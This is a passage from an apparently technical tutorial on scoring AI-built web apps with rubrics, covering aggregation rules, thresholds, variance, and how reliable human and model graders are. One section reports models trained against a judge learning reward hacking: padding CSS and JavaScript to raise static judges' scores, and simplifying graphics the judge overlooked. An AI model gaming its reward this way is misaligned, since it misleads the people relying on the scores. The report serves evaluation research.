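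A "blocked" verdict should name the fault that caused it, and "could not test" should lead to another attempt by a different method.

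## Turning item verdicts into a score

Grading an expense tracker with this rubric produces ten verdicts. Anyone comparing trackers will want to combine them into a single number or a pass or fail, and the rule for combining them can matter as much as the verdicts. In *JoyFrontBench*, Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two methods to score applications written by five models. The average task score was 87.69%, but only 51.52% of runs produced an application that did everything its main purpose required.

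### The main rules

- share passed = items passed ÷ all items
- weighted mean = total weight of the items passed ÷ total weight of all items
- core-task gate: the application fails if any core task fails, whatever its other scores
- weakest dimension: the application passes if min(intention, static, dynamic) ≥ 0.8

The share of items passed gives every item equal weight. The tracker's rubric has nine items on behavior and one on appearance, so appearance counts for a tenth of the score although nobody decided that it should. A weighted mean makes the weights explicit. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, also allows negative weights. If a tracker earns 8 of 10 points but loses an expense the user never deleted, a 3-point penalty lowers its score from 0.8 to 0.5.

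The gate in *JoyFrontBench* has two levels:

```text
a core task passes if
    every mandatory criterion passes, and
    at least 80% of all its criteria pass
the application succeeds if
    it builds and runs, and
    every core task passes in the same run
```

Adding, filtering and deleting would be core tasks for the tracker. Individual core tasks passed about 80% of the time in the benchmark. Three independent tasks with that pass rate would all pass only 51% of the time, so an application can often fail the gate even though each part usually works. An average can still be high when an application fails. In a separate set of 30 problems, 32.3% of failed runs still had a task score of at least 90%.

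The 80% threshold makes optional criteria effectively mandatory for many tasks. The benchmark has 2,596 criteria for 764 tasks, an average of 3.4 per task, and an application that misses one of four criteria scores only 75% and fails. The threshold was the only reason for failure in 28.6% of the failed runs, and some of those runs may have missed just one optional criterion.

*WebRISE* counts a requirement as met only if all its checks pass. An expense tracker therefore gets no credit for deletion if the row disappears but the expense comes back. The score also depends on how many checks the contract's writers added, because each extra check makes a requirement harder to meet.

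*WebRISE* then calculates coverage for each task and averages the results, giving every task the same weight. Suppose a model meets both requirements of a small task and 5 of the 20 requirements of a large one. Averaging by task gives 62.5%, while pooling the requirements gives 7 out of 22, or 32%. Averaging by task makes sense when each task represents one user's request, since a user with a short request matters as much as a user with a long one.

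### Two trackers with the same mean

Suppose one tracker scores 0.9 for behavior and 0.6 for appearance, and another scores 0.5 and 1.0. Both have a mean of 0.75.

| Rule | Plain tracker (0.9, 0.6) | Polished tracker (0.5, 1.0) | Value judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two scores | 0.75 | 0.75 | Good looks make up for broken functions, point for point |
| Weighted mean, 70% behavior | 0.81 | 0.65 | Functions matter more, but looks can still compensate |
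| Share passed, with 10 behavior and 20 appearance items | 0.70 | 0.83 | Whatever has more items matters more |
| Harmonic mean | 0.72 | 0.67 | An uneven application is worse than an even one |
| Lowest score at least 0.8 | Fail | Fail | Neither side can make up for the other |
| Core-task gate | Depends on the failed item | Almost certainly fail | Some functions are not negotiable |

The harmonic mean of two scores, 2 ÷ (1/*a* + 1/*b*), lies between their minimum and their ordinary mean. *WebCompass* (Lei, Che and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version to combine item scores.

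The two averages aren't enough to decide whether an app passes the gate. The plain tracker passes if its only behavioral faults are minor, but it fails if it can't delete expenses, despite scoring 0.9.

For an expense tracker, the gate seems the best of these rules, with the two scores reported beside it, because someone can record a month's spending in an ugly tracker but not in one with half its functions broken. The weakest-dimension rule rejects both trackers, which is harsh for a private budget sheet but reasonable for a shop's public page.

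### Where to put the threshold

In *MiniAppBench*, Zhang and colleagues compared their weakest-dimension rule with experts' verdicts on 200 tasks for each of three models. The rule agreed with the experts on 90.7% to 94.5% of the applications, depending on the model. When applications were passed on their average score instead, agreement was only 79.2% to 84.3%, even with the best of four cutoffs for each model. This is decent evidence for using the weakest dimension, but the rule's cutoff of 0.8 was also the one that gave the best results on these same tasks, so agreement on new tasks may be somewhat lower.

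Moving the cutoff changes the pass rates a lot but barely changes the ranking. GPT-5.2 passes 71.1% of the tasks at a cutoff of 0.6 and 35.4% at 0.9, but no model moves more than two places from its rank at 0.8. It is therefore safer to claim that one model beats another than to claim that a model succeeds 45% of the time.

A cutoff is also specific to one judge. With the cutoff at 0.8, GPT-5.2 passed 11.0% of the applications it had built, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview passed 46.0% of them, and Qwen3-Coder passed 75.5%. A tester who changes the judge has to set the cutoff again using human verdicts.

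### What weights can and cannot do

Weights usually express importance, so an item that checks deletion might get a weight of 3, and one that checks whether the total is legible might get 1. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the items and verdicts fixed and found that neither weighting the items nor combining their scores up a tree consistently improved the rubric. That's plausible, because weights matter only when applications fail different items. The result suggests improving the items first.

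*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) argues for weighting items by reliability instead, because equal weights give a doubtful verdict as much influence as a confident one. But the items that are easiest to check may then dominate the score. For example, a program can calculate the contrast of the total almost without error, but the user cares more about whether deletion works.

Importance and reliability may sometimes point the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Flash, grade research reports on 931 criteria that experts had weighted from 1 to 3. Chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was lowest on the least important criteria:

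| Weight | Meaning | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nice to have | 0.477 |
| 2 | Supporting | 0.566 |
| 3 | Core | 0.532 |

In that data, weighting by importance also reduced the influence of the verdicts on which the two graders agreed least. But on reports by Gemini DeepResearch, the graders agreed least on the core criteria (0.314). Given this exception, and because the data covers research reports rather than web applications, a tester should measure agreement on the core items before giving them triple weight.

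### Trimmed and standardized scores

*WebCraftBench* scores aesthetics and usability on a scale, so it first has to settle on one score per application. One model call lists the application's strengths, another lists its defects, and a final judge checks both lists and gives a score from 0 to 5. The final judge does this five times. Liu and colleagues drop the highest and lowest scores, average the other three and multiply by 20:

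- score = 20 × (sum of five scores − highest − lowest) ÷ 3

If the scores are 3.4, 3.6, 3.5, 3.7 and 1.5, the result is 70, whereas an ordinary mean would give 63. Trimming protects against one stray judgment but not against errors in the lists of strengths and defects, because all five judgments use the same lists.

Averaging these scores across dimensions would create another hidden weight. The models' mean scores spread over 26.8 points in aesthetics but only 10.4 in the share of functional criteria met, so aesthetics would largely decide the ranking. Liu and colleagues therefore standardize each dimension:

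- standardized score = (model's mean − mean of all models) ÷ standard deviation across models

The total is the average of aesthetics, usability and requirement alignment. Alignment is itself the average of functional, content and visual criteria, so each of those counts for a ninth of the total. Aesthetics and the visual criteria together make up four ninths, a weighting that rests on a fairly strong assumption about how much users care about appearance.

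A low standardized score is easy to misread as a high failure rate. MiniMax-M3 met 87.2% of the functional criteria, but its standardized score is −2.37 because the average was 93.7% and the other models were close to it.

The scores also depend on which models take part. Suppose one model leads another by ten points in aesthetics and trails it by ten in usability. It ranks higher if the models as a group differ less in aesthetics than in usability, because each aesthetic point then counts for more. Adding a model that writes very ugly applications widens the spread in aesthetics and can reverse the order of the first two, even though neither has changed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using fixed reference values in future. Until a benchmark has those, its standardized scores can't be compared with scores from a different group of models, so the raw scores are worth reporting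 too.

### Blocked and untested items

Suppose a tracker has no filter. It passes six of the ten items in its rubric, fails item 3, and can't attempt the three other items that need a filter. Leaving out the blocked items gives it 6 out of 7, or 86%. A second tracker filters the list correctly but fails those three items. It scores 7 out of 10, or 70%, which is lower than the score of the tracker with no filter.

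Blocked items should therefore stay in the denominator and score zero, as skipped transitions do in *WebRISE*, because the score measures how much of the request the user received, and this user received none of the four items. The list of faults should still count the missing filter once.

Lei and colleagues give zero for function and appearance when an application doesn't build, but judge a partly rendered page only on the components the tester can reach. The second rule carries the same risk that a page will score higher because parts of it are missing.

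Items that don't apply should not count in the denominator, since no application could earn them. Untested items are harder to score because the fault lies with the tester. *Autorubric* offers four options for items a grader can't judge. SKIP, the default, drops the item. ZERO and FAIL give no credit, and PARTIAL gives part of the credit, such as half. Dropping an untested item assumes that the application would have done about as well on it as on the rest, which may be too generous.

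When some items are untested, a range is more honest than a single score. With seven passes, one failure and two untested items, the score is 88% if the tester drops the two, but the true figure could be anywhere from 70% to 90%. Qiao and colleagues rerun tests that fail because of the infrastructure, then give zero to any run that is still missing. This is strict, but it prevents a model from scoring higher because its worst runs are missing.

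### Variation between generations and between gradings

A model asked twice for an expense tracker writes two different trackers, and a grader that tests one tracker twice may give different verdicts. Separating these requires two experiments. Zhang and colleagues had models build applications for 200 tasks five times, and also graded a single set of applications five times. The standard deviations of the pass rate, in percentage points, were these:

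| Model | Five generations | Five gradings of one generation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.84 | 0.42 |

The first column includes variation from both generation and grading, because each new generation also needs a new grading. Variances add, so for GPT-5.2 the standard deviation due to generation alone is roughly √(1.58² − 1.14²), or 1.1 points. Generation and grading therefore contribute about equally for that model, although five runs give only a rough estimate.

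Individual tasks were also stable, and about 90% to 95% of them got the same verdict in all five generations. *JoyFrontBench* found far more variation, with an average of 48.6% of its problems having both successes and failures across three runs. Its applications have to pass several core tasks together, which gives each run more ways to fail. Each run repeated both the generation and the grading, so the variation could have come from either or both.

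Two models with nearly the same success rate can behave very differently across runs:

| Model | Success rate | Succeeded in all three runs | Succeeded at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 56.67% | 20.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.71% | 40.0% | 77.1% |

Someone who can try again and recognize a good result might prefer Kimi K3, but GPT-5.6 Sol is the better choice for someone who needs the same request to work every time.

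### How uncertain a pass rate is

GPT-5.2 had the highest pass rate in *MiniAppBench*, 45.46% on 500 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample of the requests that matter, the approximate 95% interval would be:

- interval = *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)
- 0.4546 ± 1.96 × √(0.4546 × 0.5454 ÷ 500) = 0.4546 ± 0.044

A score of 45.46% on 500 tasks has a margin of error of 4.4 points either way, giving a range of about 41% to 50%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because a model wrote 423 of the tasks as variants of real queries, and related tasks give less information than unrelated ones. Some results also seem to be missing, since 45.46% of 500 isn't a whole number. GPT-5.2's 82.35% on lifestyle tasks can only be 14 out of 17, but that group has 32 tasks. If the same share were missing from every group, about 266 tasks would remain, and the margin would be 6.0 points.

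Repeated runs reduce the variation from generation and grading but not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. With GPT-5.2's run-to-run variation scaled to 500 tasks, five runs would narrow the margin of error only from 4.4 points to about 4.0. Adding tasks would help more. Repetition helps more in *JoyFrontBench*, where results vary a lot between runs. For a typical model on its 70 test problems, three runs narrow the margin from about 12 points to 9, which is still far too wide to separate the top three models. Their success rates differ by less than two points (121 successes in 210 runs for first place and 117 for third).

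When two models attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them more precisely by counting only the tasks where their results differ. Suppose the first model passes 22 more of the 500 tasks than the second, a lead of 4.4 points. If the tester treats the two pass rates as unrelated, the margin of error is about 6 points, so the lead could be chance. But if the models differ on only 100 tasks, with the first passing 61 of them and the second passing the other 39, the margin of error is about 3.9 points, and the first model is probably better on tasks like these.

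## How far human and model graders can be trusted

A tracker's score depends on the accuracy of the verdicts behind it, and graders make mistakes even with a good rubric. To estimate how many mistakes they make, researchers usually have people and a model grade the same applications and count how often the verdicts match. This count is easy to misread because two graders will often agree by chance.

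### Agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same verdict. Suppose two graders judge 100 rubric items:

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| First grader passes | 70 | 10 |
| First grader fails | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 items, so raw agreement is 80%. But each of them passes 80% of the items. If they gave out passes at random at that rate, both would pass an item 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both would fail it 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement goes beyond this:

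- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
- kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is low here because the graders agree mostly on items that work. When the first grader marks an item as failed, the second agrees only half the time.

If the same two graders had both passed 40 items and both failed 40, raw agreement would still be 80%, but kappa would be 0.60. If they had both passed 90 items and each failed a different five of the other ten, raw agreement would be 90% and kappa would be −0.05. Kappa therefore depends on how common failures are, so comparing kappas from different test sets is risky too. The four counts in the table are worth publishing because anyone can calculate both measures from them.

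### How 2025 models compared with people

For *WebDevJudge*, Li and colleagues had experts label 654 pairs of web applications. The experts preferred the first application in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and called the other 109 ties. GPT-4.1 did best of the 17 models tested as judges, matching 70.34% of the labels, compared with 84.56% for people.

Ties cause much of the difficulty. A judge that never calls a tie can match at most 545 of the 654 labels (83.3%), because the other 109 are ties. With ties left out, GPT-4.1 matched 83.5%. If that figure covers the 545 pairs with a winner, GPT-4.1 was right on 455 of them and on only five of the 109 ties. To call a tie, a judge must decide that a difference is too small to matter, and human annotators disagreed most about this before they had rubrics.

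The judges did better when they compared two applications directly than when they scored each one separately and the higher total won. Average agreement across the 17 models was 65.8% for direct comparison and 55.4% for separate scores. But a comparison can't show that an application works, since the better of two expense trackers may still delete the wrong expense.

In direct comparisons, the verdict can depend on the order of the applications. Li and colleagues tested this by swapping the order, giving the judges no criteria but telling them to ignore the order. GPT-4.1 kept the same verdict on 83.3% of the pairs, favored the second position on 15.8%, and favored the first on 0.9%. DeepSeek-V3 tended to favor the first position. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most consistent, with the same verdict on 89.6% of the pairs.

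Swapping the order changed overall agreement with the experts by at most about 1.5 points, so a tester who looks only at that number would miss the verdicts that changed with the order. Those verdicts weren't concentrated among ties. A simple precaution is to run both orders and send the pair to a person if the winner changes.

### Code and screenshots

Li and colleagues also varied what the judges saw. These are averages for the five models that could read images:

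| Evidence | Compared directly | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| Opening screenshot only | 60.3% | 53.7% |
| Code only | 66.8% | 56.4% |
| Both | 68.1% | 55.6% |

The judges relied mostly on code, as the judge in *ArtifactsBench* did. One reason is that an opening screenshot can't show whether deletion or filtering works, so this is a weak test of how much a good series of screenshots could help.

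These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones probably read images better. Still, relying on a grader to tell 12.00 from 16.50 in a screenshot is an unnecessary risk. It's better to read the total from the DOM and use the screenshot to check that the user can see it.

### Equal accuracy, opposite errors

The 502 single tasks in WebDevJudge-Unit show how much one accuracy figure can hide. A browser agent, UI-TARS-1.5, tried each task on the page, while GPT-4.1 only read the code. Both were right 75.1% of the time. Their published precision and recall imply these counts:

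| Error | Agent using the page | GPT-4.1 reading code |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a task that works (279 tasks) | 83 | 28 |
| Approved a task that doesn't work (223 tasks) | 42 | 97 |

GPT-4.1 approved more than twice as many broken tasks as the agent did. Someone checking applications before release would prefer the agent, while someone looking for the few working ones in a large batch might prefer GPT-4.1.

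Li and colleagues then combined them by counting a task as possible if either one approved it. Although this meant running an agent on every page, in a test on preferences between applications it raised GPT-4.1's agreement with the experts only from 65.0% to 66.2%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 66.3% to 67.6%.

### What the 2026 studies found

In *WebCraftBench*, Liu and colleagues compared the benchmark's scores with human votes on 197 pairs of applications. The application with the higher total score was also the voters' choice in 168 pairs, or 85.3%. With a sample this size, the margin of error is about five points either way. Agreement depended heavily on how far apart the two standardized scores were:

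| Score difference | Pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.25 | 65 | 73.8% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 52 | 86.5% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 30 | 86.7% |
| 0.75 or more | 50 | 98.0% |

The overall 85.3% therefore partly depends on how many close pairs the sample contained. A tester can trust a large score difference much more than a small one.

Liu and colleagues also replaced the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of the 136 pairs of models, 130 stayed in the same order. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked sixth when it was the judge and seventh when Gemini was, so there's little sign that it favored its own applications. But the average usability score rose from 60.1 to 75.7, so a pass mark set for one judge wouldn't suit the other.

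Both judges worked from the same records of an agent exploring the applications. If the agent never found a tracker's filter, neither judge could see whether it worked. The test shows that the ranking holds with a different judge, but using a different agent could still change it.

In *MiniAppBench*, Zhang and colleagues had four experts grade 600 applications as pass or fail, 200 from each of three models. The experts agreed closely, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.89. The benchmark's agent, MiniAppEval, matched the experts' combined verdict on over 90% of the applications from each model.

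How impressive that is depends on how many applications were bad. One of the other judges that Zhang and colleagues tried passed nothing at the strictest cutoff, so its accuracy equals the share of applications that the experts failed. This makes it possible to estimate kappa:

| Model that built the applications | Agreement with experts | Agreement if the agent failed everything | Approximate kappa |
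|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 94.5% | 81.5% | 0.82 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 90.7% | 73.5% | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.3% | 56.5% | 0.84 |

Raw agreement is highest for GLM-4.7, but kappa is highest for GPT-5.2. Most of GLM-4.7's applications were bad, which made it easier to agree on them. The kappas are approximate because some of the published percentages can't come from exactly 200 applications.

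These results are strong, but probably a little optimistic. Zhang and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Pro-Preview to run the agent because, of five candidates, it agreed most with the experts on the same 200 tasks. The candidate that does best on one sample usually does slightly worse on the next.

*WebRISE* reports agreement on single interactions, such as whether deleting an expense has the required result. On 300 cases, the automatic verdict matched the human majority 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.74. Two people matched each other 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.81. For visual quality, the kappas were 0.69 and 0.77, respectively.

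However, the kappas are too high for the raw agreement. With only two possible verdicts, graders who agree 84% of the time would agree at least about 49% of the time by chance, which limits kappa to about 0.69. The reported 0.74 would be possible with three or more grades, but according to the study's description, kappa was based on pass or fail. The raw figures of 84% and 88% are therefore safer to use.

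The annotators also judged the record of the automatic test, and the case files included the automatic verdict. If the agent overlooked a button, the annotators may have had no way to know. If they could see the verdict while judging, it may have influenced them. Either problem would make the evaluator look better than it is.

### Why these figures don't form a ranking

The headline figures range from 70% to 94.5%, but they answer different questions:

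| Study | Question | Where the labels came from | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Which application is better? | Experts with rubrics | 17% of pairs | 70.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Which application is better? | Votes corrected by annotators | None reported | 85.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Does the application pass? | Four experts | Not possible | 90.7% to 94.5% |
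| *WebRISE* | Does one interaction work? | People reading test records | Not possible | 84% |

The 15-point gap between the first two rows, from studies about a year apart, may overstate how much judges have improved. Without ties, GPT-4.1 reached 83.5% in the older study, which is within the margin of error of 85.3%. The newer judges may still be better, since the two sets of pairs differ in difficulty. Li and colleagues removed applications that were blank or failed to start, which would have been easy to judge. Measuring the improvement would require running the old and new judges on the same pairs.

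### What a vote on Code Arena measures

On Code Arena, people can test both applications in a pair however they like before choosing one, but the vote itself doesn't show what they tested or for how long.

This matters most for faults that take several steps to find. Suppose a voter compares two expense trackers, one that works correctly and one that deletes the wrong expense when a filter is on. To notice the difference, the voter has to add several expenses, choose a category, delete an entry and then look at the full list. A voter who adds only one expense will see both trackers appear to work, and will probably choose the one with nicer colors. That vote is reasonable given what the voter saw, but it doesn't show which tracker deletes expenses correctly.

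A careful voter may also prefer the broken tracker, just as one voter preferred a polished game that crashed to a plain Sudoku that worked. Such votes record preferences, which, unlike totals, aren't correct or incorrect.

Raw votes are also noisy. In *WebDevJudge*, experts without a rubric matched only about half of the original votes. The 85.3% agreement in *WebCraftBench* is with votes that annotators had reviewed and corrected. Agreement with the original votes may well have been lower.

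Votes on sites like Code Arena are much more useful for finding out which models people tend to prefer than for checking whether a particular application works, because mistakes and differences in taste partly cancel out over thousands of comparisons. In September 2026, *WebCraftBench* and Code Arena ranked the same 17 models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. The match is more convincing because the two used different settings for some of the models.

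### Making judges cite evidence

*WebCraftBench* requires its model judge to cite evidence for each verdict. This makes verdicts much easier to audit, because a person can look up the cited step instead of testing the whole application again. It's less clear whether it makes them more accurate. The full procedure, in which the judge lists strengths and defects and checks both, produced average scores 15.5 points lower for aesthetics and 8.5 points lower for usability than a single round of judging. It also spread out scores that had been close together. Liu and colleagues didn't report whether the lower scores were closer to human judgments, so the judge may have become more accurate or just more severe.

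### Judging before seeing the request

Zhang and colleagues tried a blind procedure in which one agent describes a page without knowing the request and a second model judges the description. It passed fewer faulty pages than the usual procedure but rejected more good ones. It was more accurate overall only because two thirds of the 165 pages were faulty. With the same error rates, the usual procedure would be more accurate if more than about 44% of the pages were good. Newer models build more good pages, so blind judging may now be the worse choice unless passing a faulty page is much worse than rejecting a good one.

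It also works less well for behavior than for pictures. An agent that doesn't know the request mentions the total may never check whether the total changes with the filter. A compromise is to tell the agent which actions to perform but not which results to expect. For the tracker, the agent would filter by Food, delete Coffee, and write down the list and total. A second model would then compare these with the rubric.

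### Grading the same thing several times

Repeated grading reduces random errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. But if it makes the same mistake each time, five verdicts are no better than one.

Model judges seem to agree with themselves more than they agree with people. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents, had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about existing programs five times. It gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 rubric items. On 200 verdicts, three models had kappas of 0.78, 0.84 and 0.88 with people, and Opus 4.5 had the highest. In a separate test with 1,306 verdicts, three judge models had kappas of 0.74 to 0.84 with one another.

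These rubrics concern code rather than web pages, but *MiniAppBench* has a similar pattern. When MiniAppEval graded the same applications five times, 95% to 96.5% of them got the same verdict every time. That is higher than its agreement with the experts, so it must make some of the same mistakes every time.

Grading a second time still helps find unstable items. If the verdict changes, the evidence is probably unclear or the agent took different steps, and a person should check the item. An unchanged verdict shows only that the judge is consistent.

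### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, tested a rubric-based judge on 671 web development tasks and eight models. The judge read the code and screenshots and used a checklist with an average of 25.9 items per task. More than a third of the items concerned functions, and the rest covered content, appearance, layout, user experience and technical quality. The table compares two judge models with human annotations, using the default prompt:

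| Judge | Rank correlation with people | Pairs of models in the same order | Agreement on individual battles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.810 | 24 of 28 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.905 | 25 of 28 | 34.2% |

The third column is calculated from the published Kendall correlations, assuming no ties in the rankings. The 15,698 battles seem to be comparisons of two applications built for the same task. Ties probably contribute to the low agreement on battles, because random guesses would match about half of the results if every battle had a winner. Even so, the judge that produced the better ranking did worse on individual battles.

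The two judges also ranked the models in almost the same order, and a stricter prompt lowered the scores without changing the rankings. The Qwen Team concludes that the rubric-based judge is robust to such choices. This holds for ranking eight models, but the figures provide almost no support for using the judge to decide which of two expense trackers is better.

### What happens when a model trains against the judge

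A judge can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many pages and training reinforces whatever scores well. This is a harder test of the judge than a benchmark, where nobody designed the pages to exploit its mistakes. During training, the model gradually learns to produce pages that the judge wrongly scores highly.

The Qwen Team compared static judges, which score code and screenshots, with an interactive judge. In the interactive judge, a planner first writes a full list of clicks and other actions, Playwright performs them and records the page, and a judge model scores the code and frames from the recording. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than having an agent decide after each step, but the plan can't be changed if a menu opens in an unexpected place.

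With the static judges, the models learned to write increasingly long CSS and JavaScript, which raised their scores without a matching improvement in the pages. Code length stayed stable with the interactive judge, and test scores were higher. The Qwen Team attributes this to basing the reward on what the page does. That's plausible, although the interactive judge also reads the code, so impressive code could in principle still raise its scores.

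The interactive judge also worked as a filter for training data. The team had a model write four versions of each page, kept the one the judge rated best, and trained the model on the selected pages. The model's score on an internal human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

A model can still exploit a judge that interacts with the pages it grades. In the small-game experiments described earlier, a model trained with such a judge learned to simplify the graphics, because the judge overlooked them when the controls worked. A judge that agrees with people on ordinary pages may therefore disagree with them on pages from a model trained against it. Anyone grading such a model needs new human labels for its pages, and ideally a different judge.

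### When judges agree with each other but not with people

When several judges disagree about a rubric item, an obvious remedy is to clarify its wording until they agree. Han and Kim tested whether this also brings them closer to people's judgments in *Agreement Without Alignment* (October 2026).

They used five judges from three companies: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The tasks were grading news summaries (a dataset called SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and chat replies (USR). People had already graded all of them. The procedure worked like this:

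1. Claude Opus 5.5, acting as editor, split each rubric into separate clauses, except for HealthBench, which already had them.
2. The judges graded a fifth of the material, and Han and Kim calculated how often they disagreed on each clause.
3. The editor rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of each rubric and never more than five. It saw the cases that had divided the judges and their reasons, but no human grades. Where possible, it added examples on which all the judges had agreed.
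4. The judges graded the rest of the material with the original and edited rubrics.

Clearer wording or added examples might help in any clause, so Han and Kim also made a control version. In it, the editor rewrote the same number of clauses, chosen at random from those that weren't among the most disputed. Han and Kim fixed the hypotheses and tests in advance, and collected 129,770 verdicts.

The table shows how agreement changed from the original rubric to the edited one, with 95% intervals. Agreement among judges is measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but can handle several graders and ordered scales. The last column uses a different measure for each dataset, so only the direction of change is comparable across datasets.

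| Material | Change in agreement among judges | Change in agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| Chat replies | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On the summaries, the judges agreed more with each other but no more with the experts. The gain came from choosing disputed clauses, since editing randomly chosen ones had almost no effect on agreement among judges. No improvement on the other two datasets met the standard set in advance. The apparent drop for medical conversations wasn't significant after allowing for the number of tests.

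Editing the random clauses gave slightly better agreement with people than editing the disputed ones on all three datasets. Each difference could be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that consensus among judges is a good substitute for human labels.

Han and Kim think this happened because the editor could not know which reading of an unclear clause the human graders had in mind. It could choose one and make all five judges follow it, but the choice might be wrong. The same could happen if the judges disagreed about whether the tracker should accept an amount of −5.00. An editor could change the item to "the tracker rejects negative amounts", and every judge would then fail a tracker that accepts them, even if the user wanted to enter refunds that way.

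A judge can explain its reasoning correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In one example, a medical criterion required a reply not to ask follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that a reply failed because it asked such questions, but then marked the criterion as met. Negatively worded criteria make this mistake more likely, so "deleting Coffee leaves Bus in the list" is safer than "the tracker does not delete other expenses".

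Three of the study's judges and its editor were Claude models, and the panel's models from other companies were all small. For the medical conversations, the edited criteria covered only 15% of the cases. The study also tested no web applications, where many rubric items have a definite answer and people are less likely to interpret them differently. Despite these limits, the finding should make testers suspicious of any rubric improved only by increasing agreement among models, since such agreement doesn't prove correctness for web pages either.

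Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. They also found that the three Claude models agreed with each other more than three small models from different companies did. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of company from the effect of model size, but choosing judges from different companies is still sensible.

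### Calibrating a grader

A tester can measure a judge's errors on their own applications instead of relying on another study's figure:

```text
1. choose applications from every model under evaluation,
   including some that work and many that don't
2. have two people use each page and grade every rubric item,
   without seeing the judge's verdicts; a third settles differences
3. use half of the applications to adjust the judge's prompt,
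   and keep the other half for measuring errors
4. for each type of item, count false passes and false failures
5. grade everything else with two judges from different companies
6. send disputed cases to a person, plus a random sample of the rest
7. repeat steps 1 to 4 when the judge or the kind of application changes
```

The people in step 2 have to use the page themselves, because a record of the agent's test would not show anything the agent missed. Step 3 keeps the items used to choose a judge or a prompt separate from the items used to measure its accuracy. Both halves should include every model, but all the verdicts on one application should be in the same half.

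Step 4 needs two separate error rates:

- false pass rate = faulty items that the judge passed ÷ all faulty items
- false failure rate = sound items that the judge failed ÷ all sound items

Here is a made-up result for a set of expense trackers:

| Type of item | Sound items failed | Faulty items passed |
|---|---|---|
| List and total after an action | 9 of 150 (6%) | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Appearance | 5 of 100 (5%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |

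The judge is fairly reliable on behavior but misses nearly a third of the visual faults, which its overall accuracy of 91% would not show. A person should check the appearance items it passes, or a program should measure properties such as contrast instead.

The rates also make it possible to correct an overall result:

- true pass rate = (judge's pass rate − false pass rate) ÷ (1 − false pass rate − false failure rate)

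If the judge passes 30% of the appearance items that should fail and fails 5% of those that should pass, and it passes 70% of the appearance items in the full set, the true pass rate is about (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.05), or 62%. This corrects the average but doesn't show which items the judge got wrong. It also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model being tested, so a tester comparing models should measure them separately for each one.

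A grader's error rate is uncertain when measured on a small sample. If a grader passes 4 of 50 faulty items, its measured false-pass rate is 8%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. When there are too few faulty items, planting faults can provide more, but planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones, so they are best counted separately.

In step 6, a case is disputed if the two judges differ, if repeated grading changes the verdict, or if the cited evidence doesn't support the verdict. Cases that neither judge could test also count as disputed, because the tester may be at fault. The reviewer should look at the page and the recorded actions and decide before seeing the judges' verdicts.

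The random sample matters because two judges can make the same mistake. If a person checks 100 verdicts on which the judges agreed and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the person finds several errors of one kind, such as totals that ignore the filter, the tester should recheck every item of that type.

Step 7 is easy to forget when a company updates a model without changing its name. Raghavendra and colleagues recommend keeping the judge on one version and comparing scores only when the same judge produced them. If the old version is no longer available, the tester can grade the labelled sample with the new one and see which error rates have changed.
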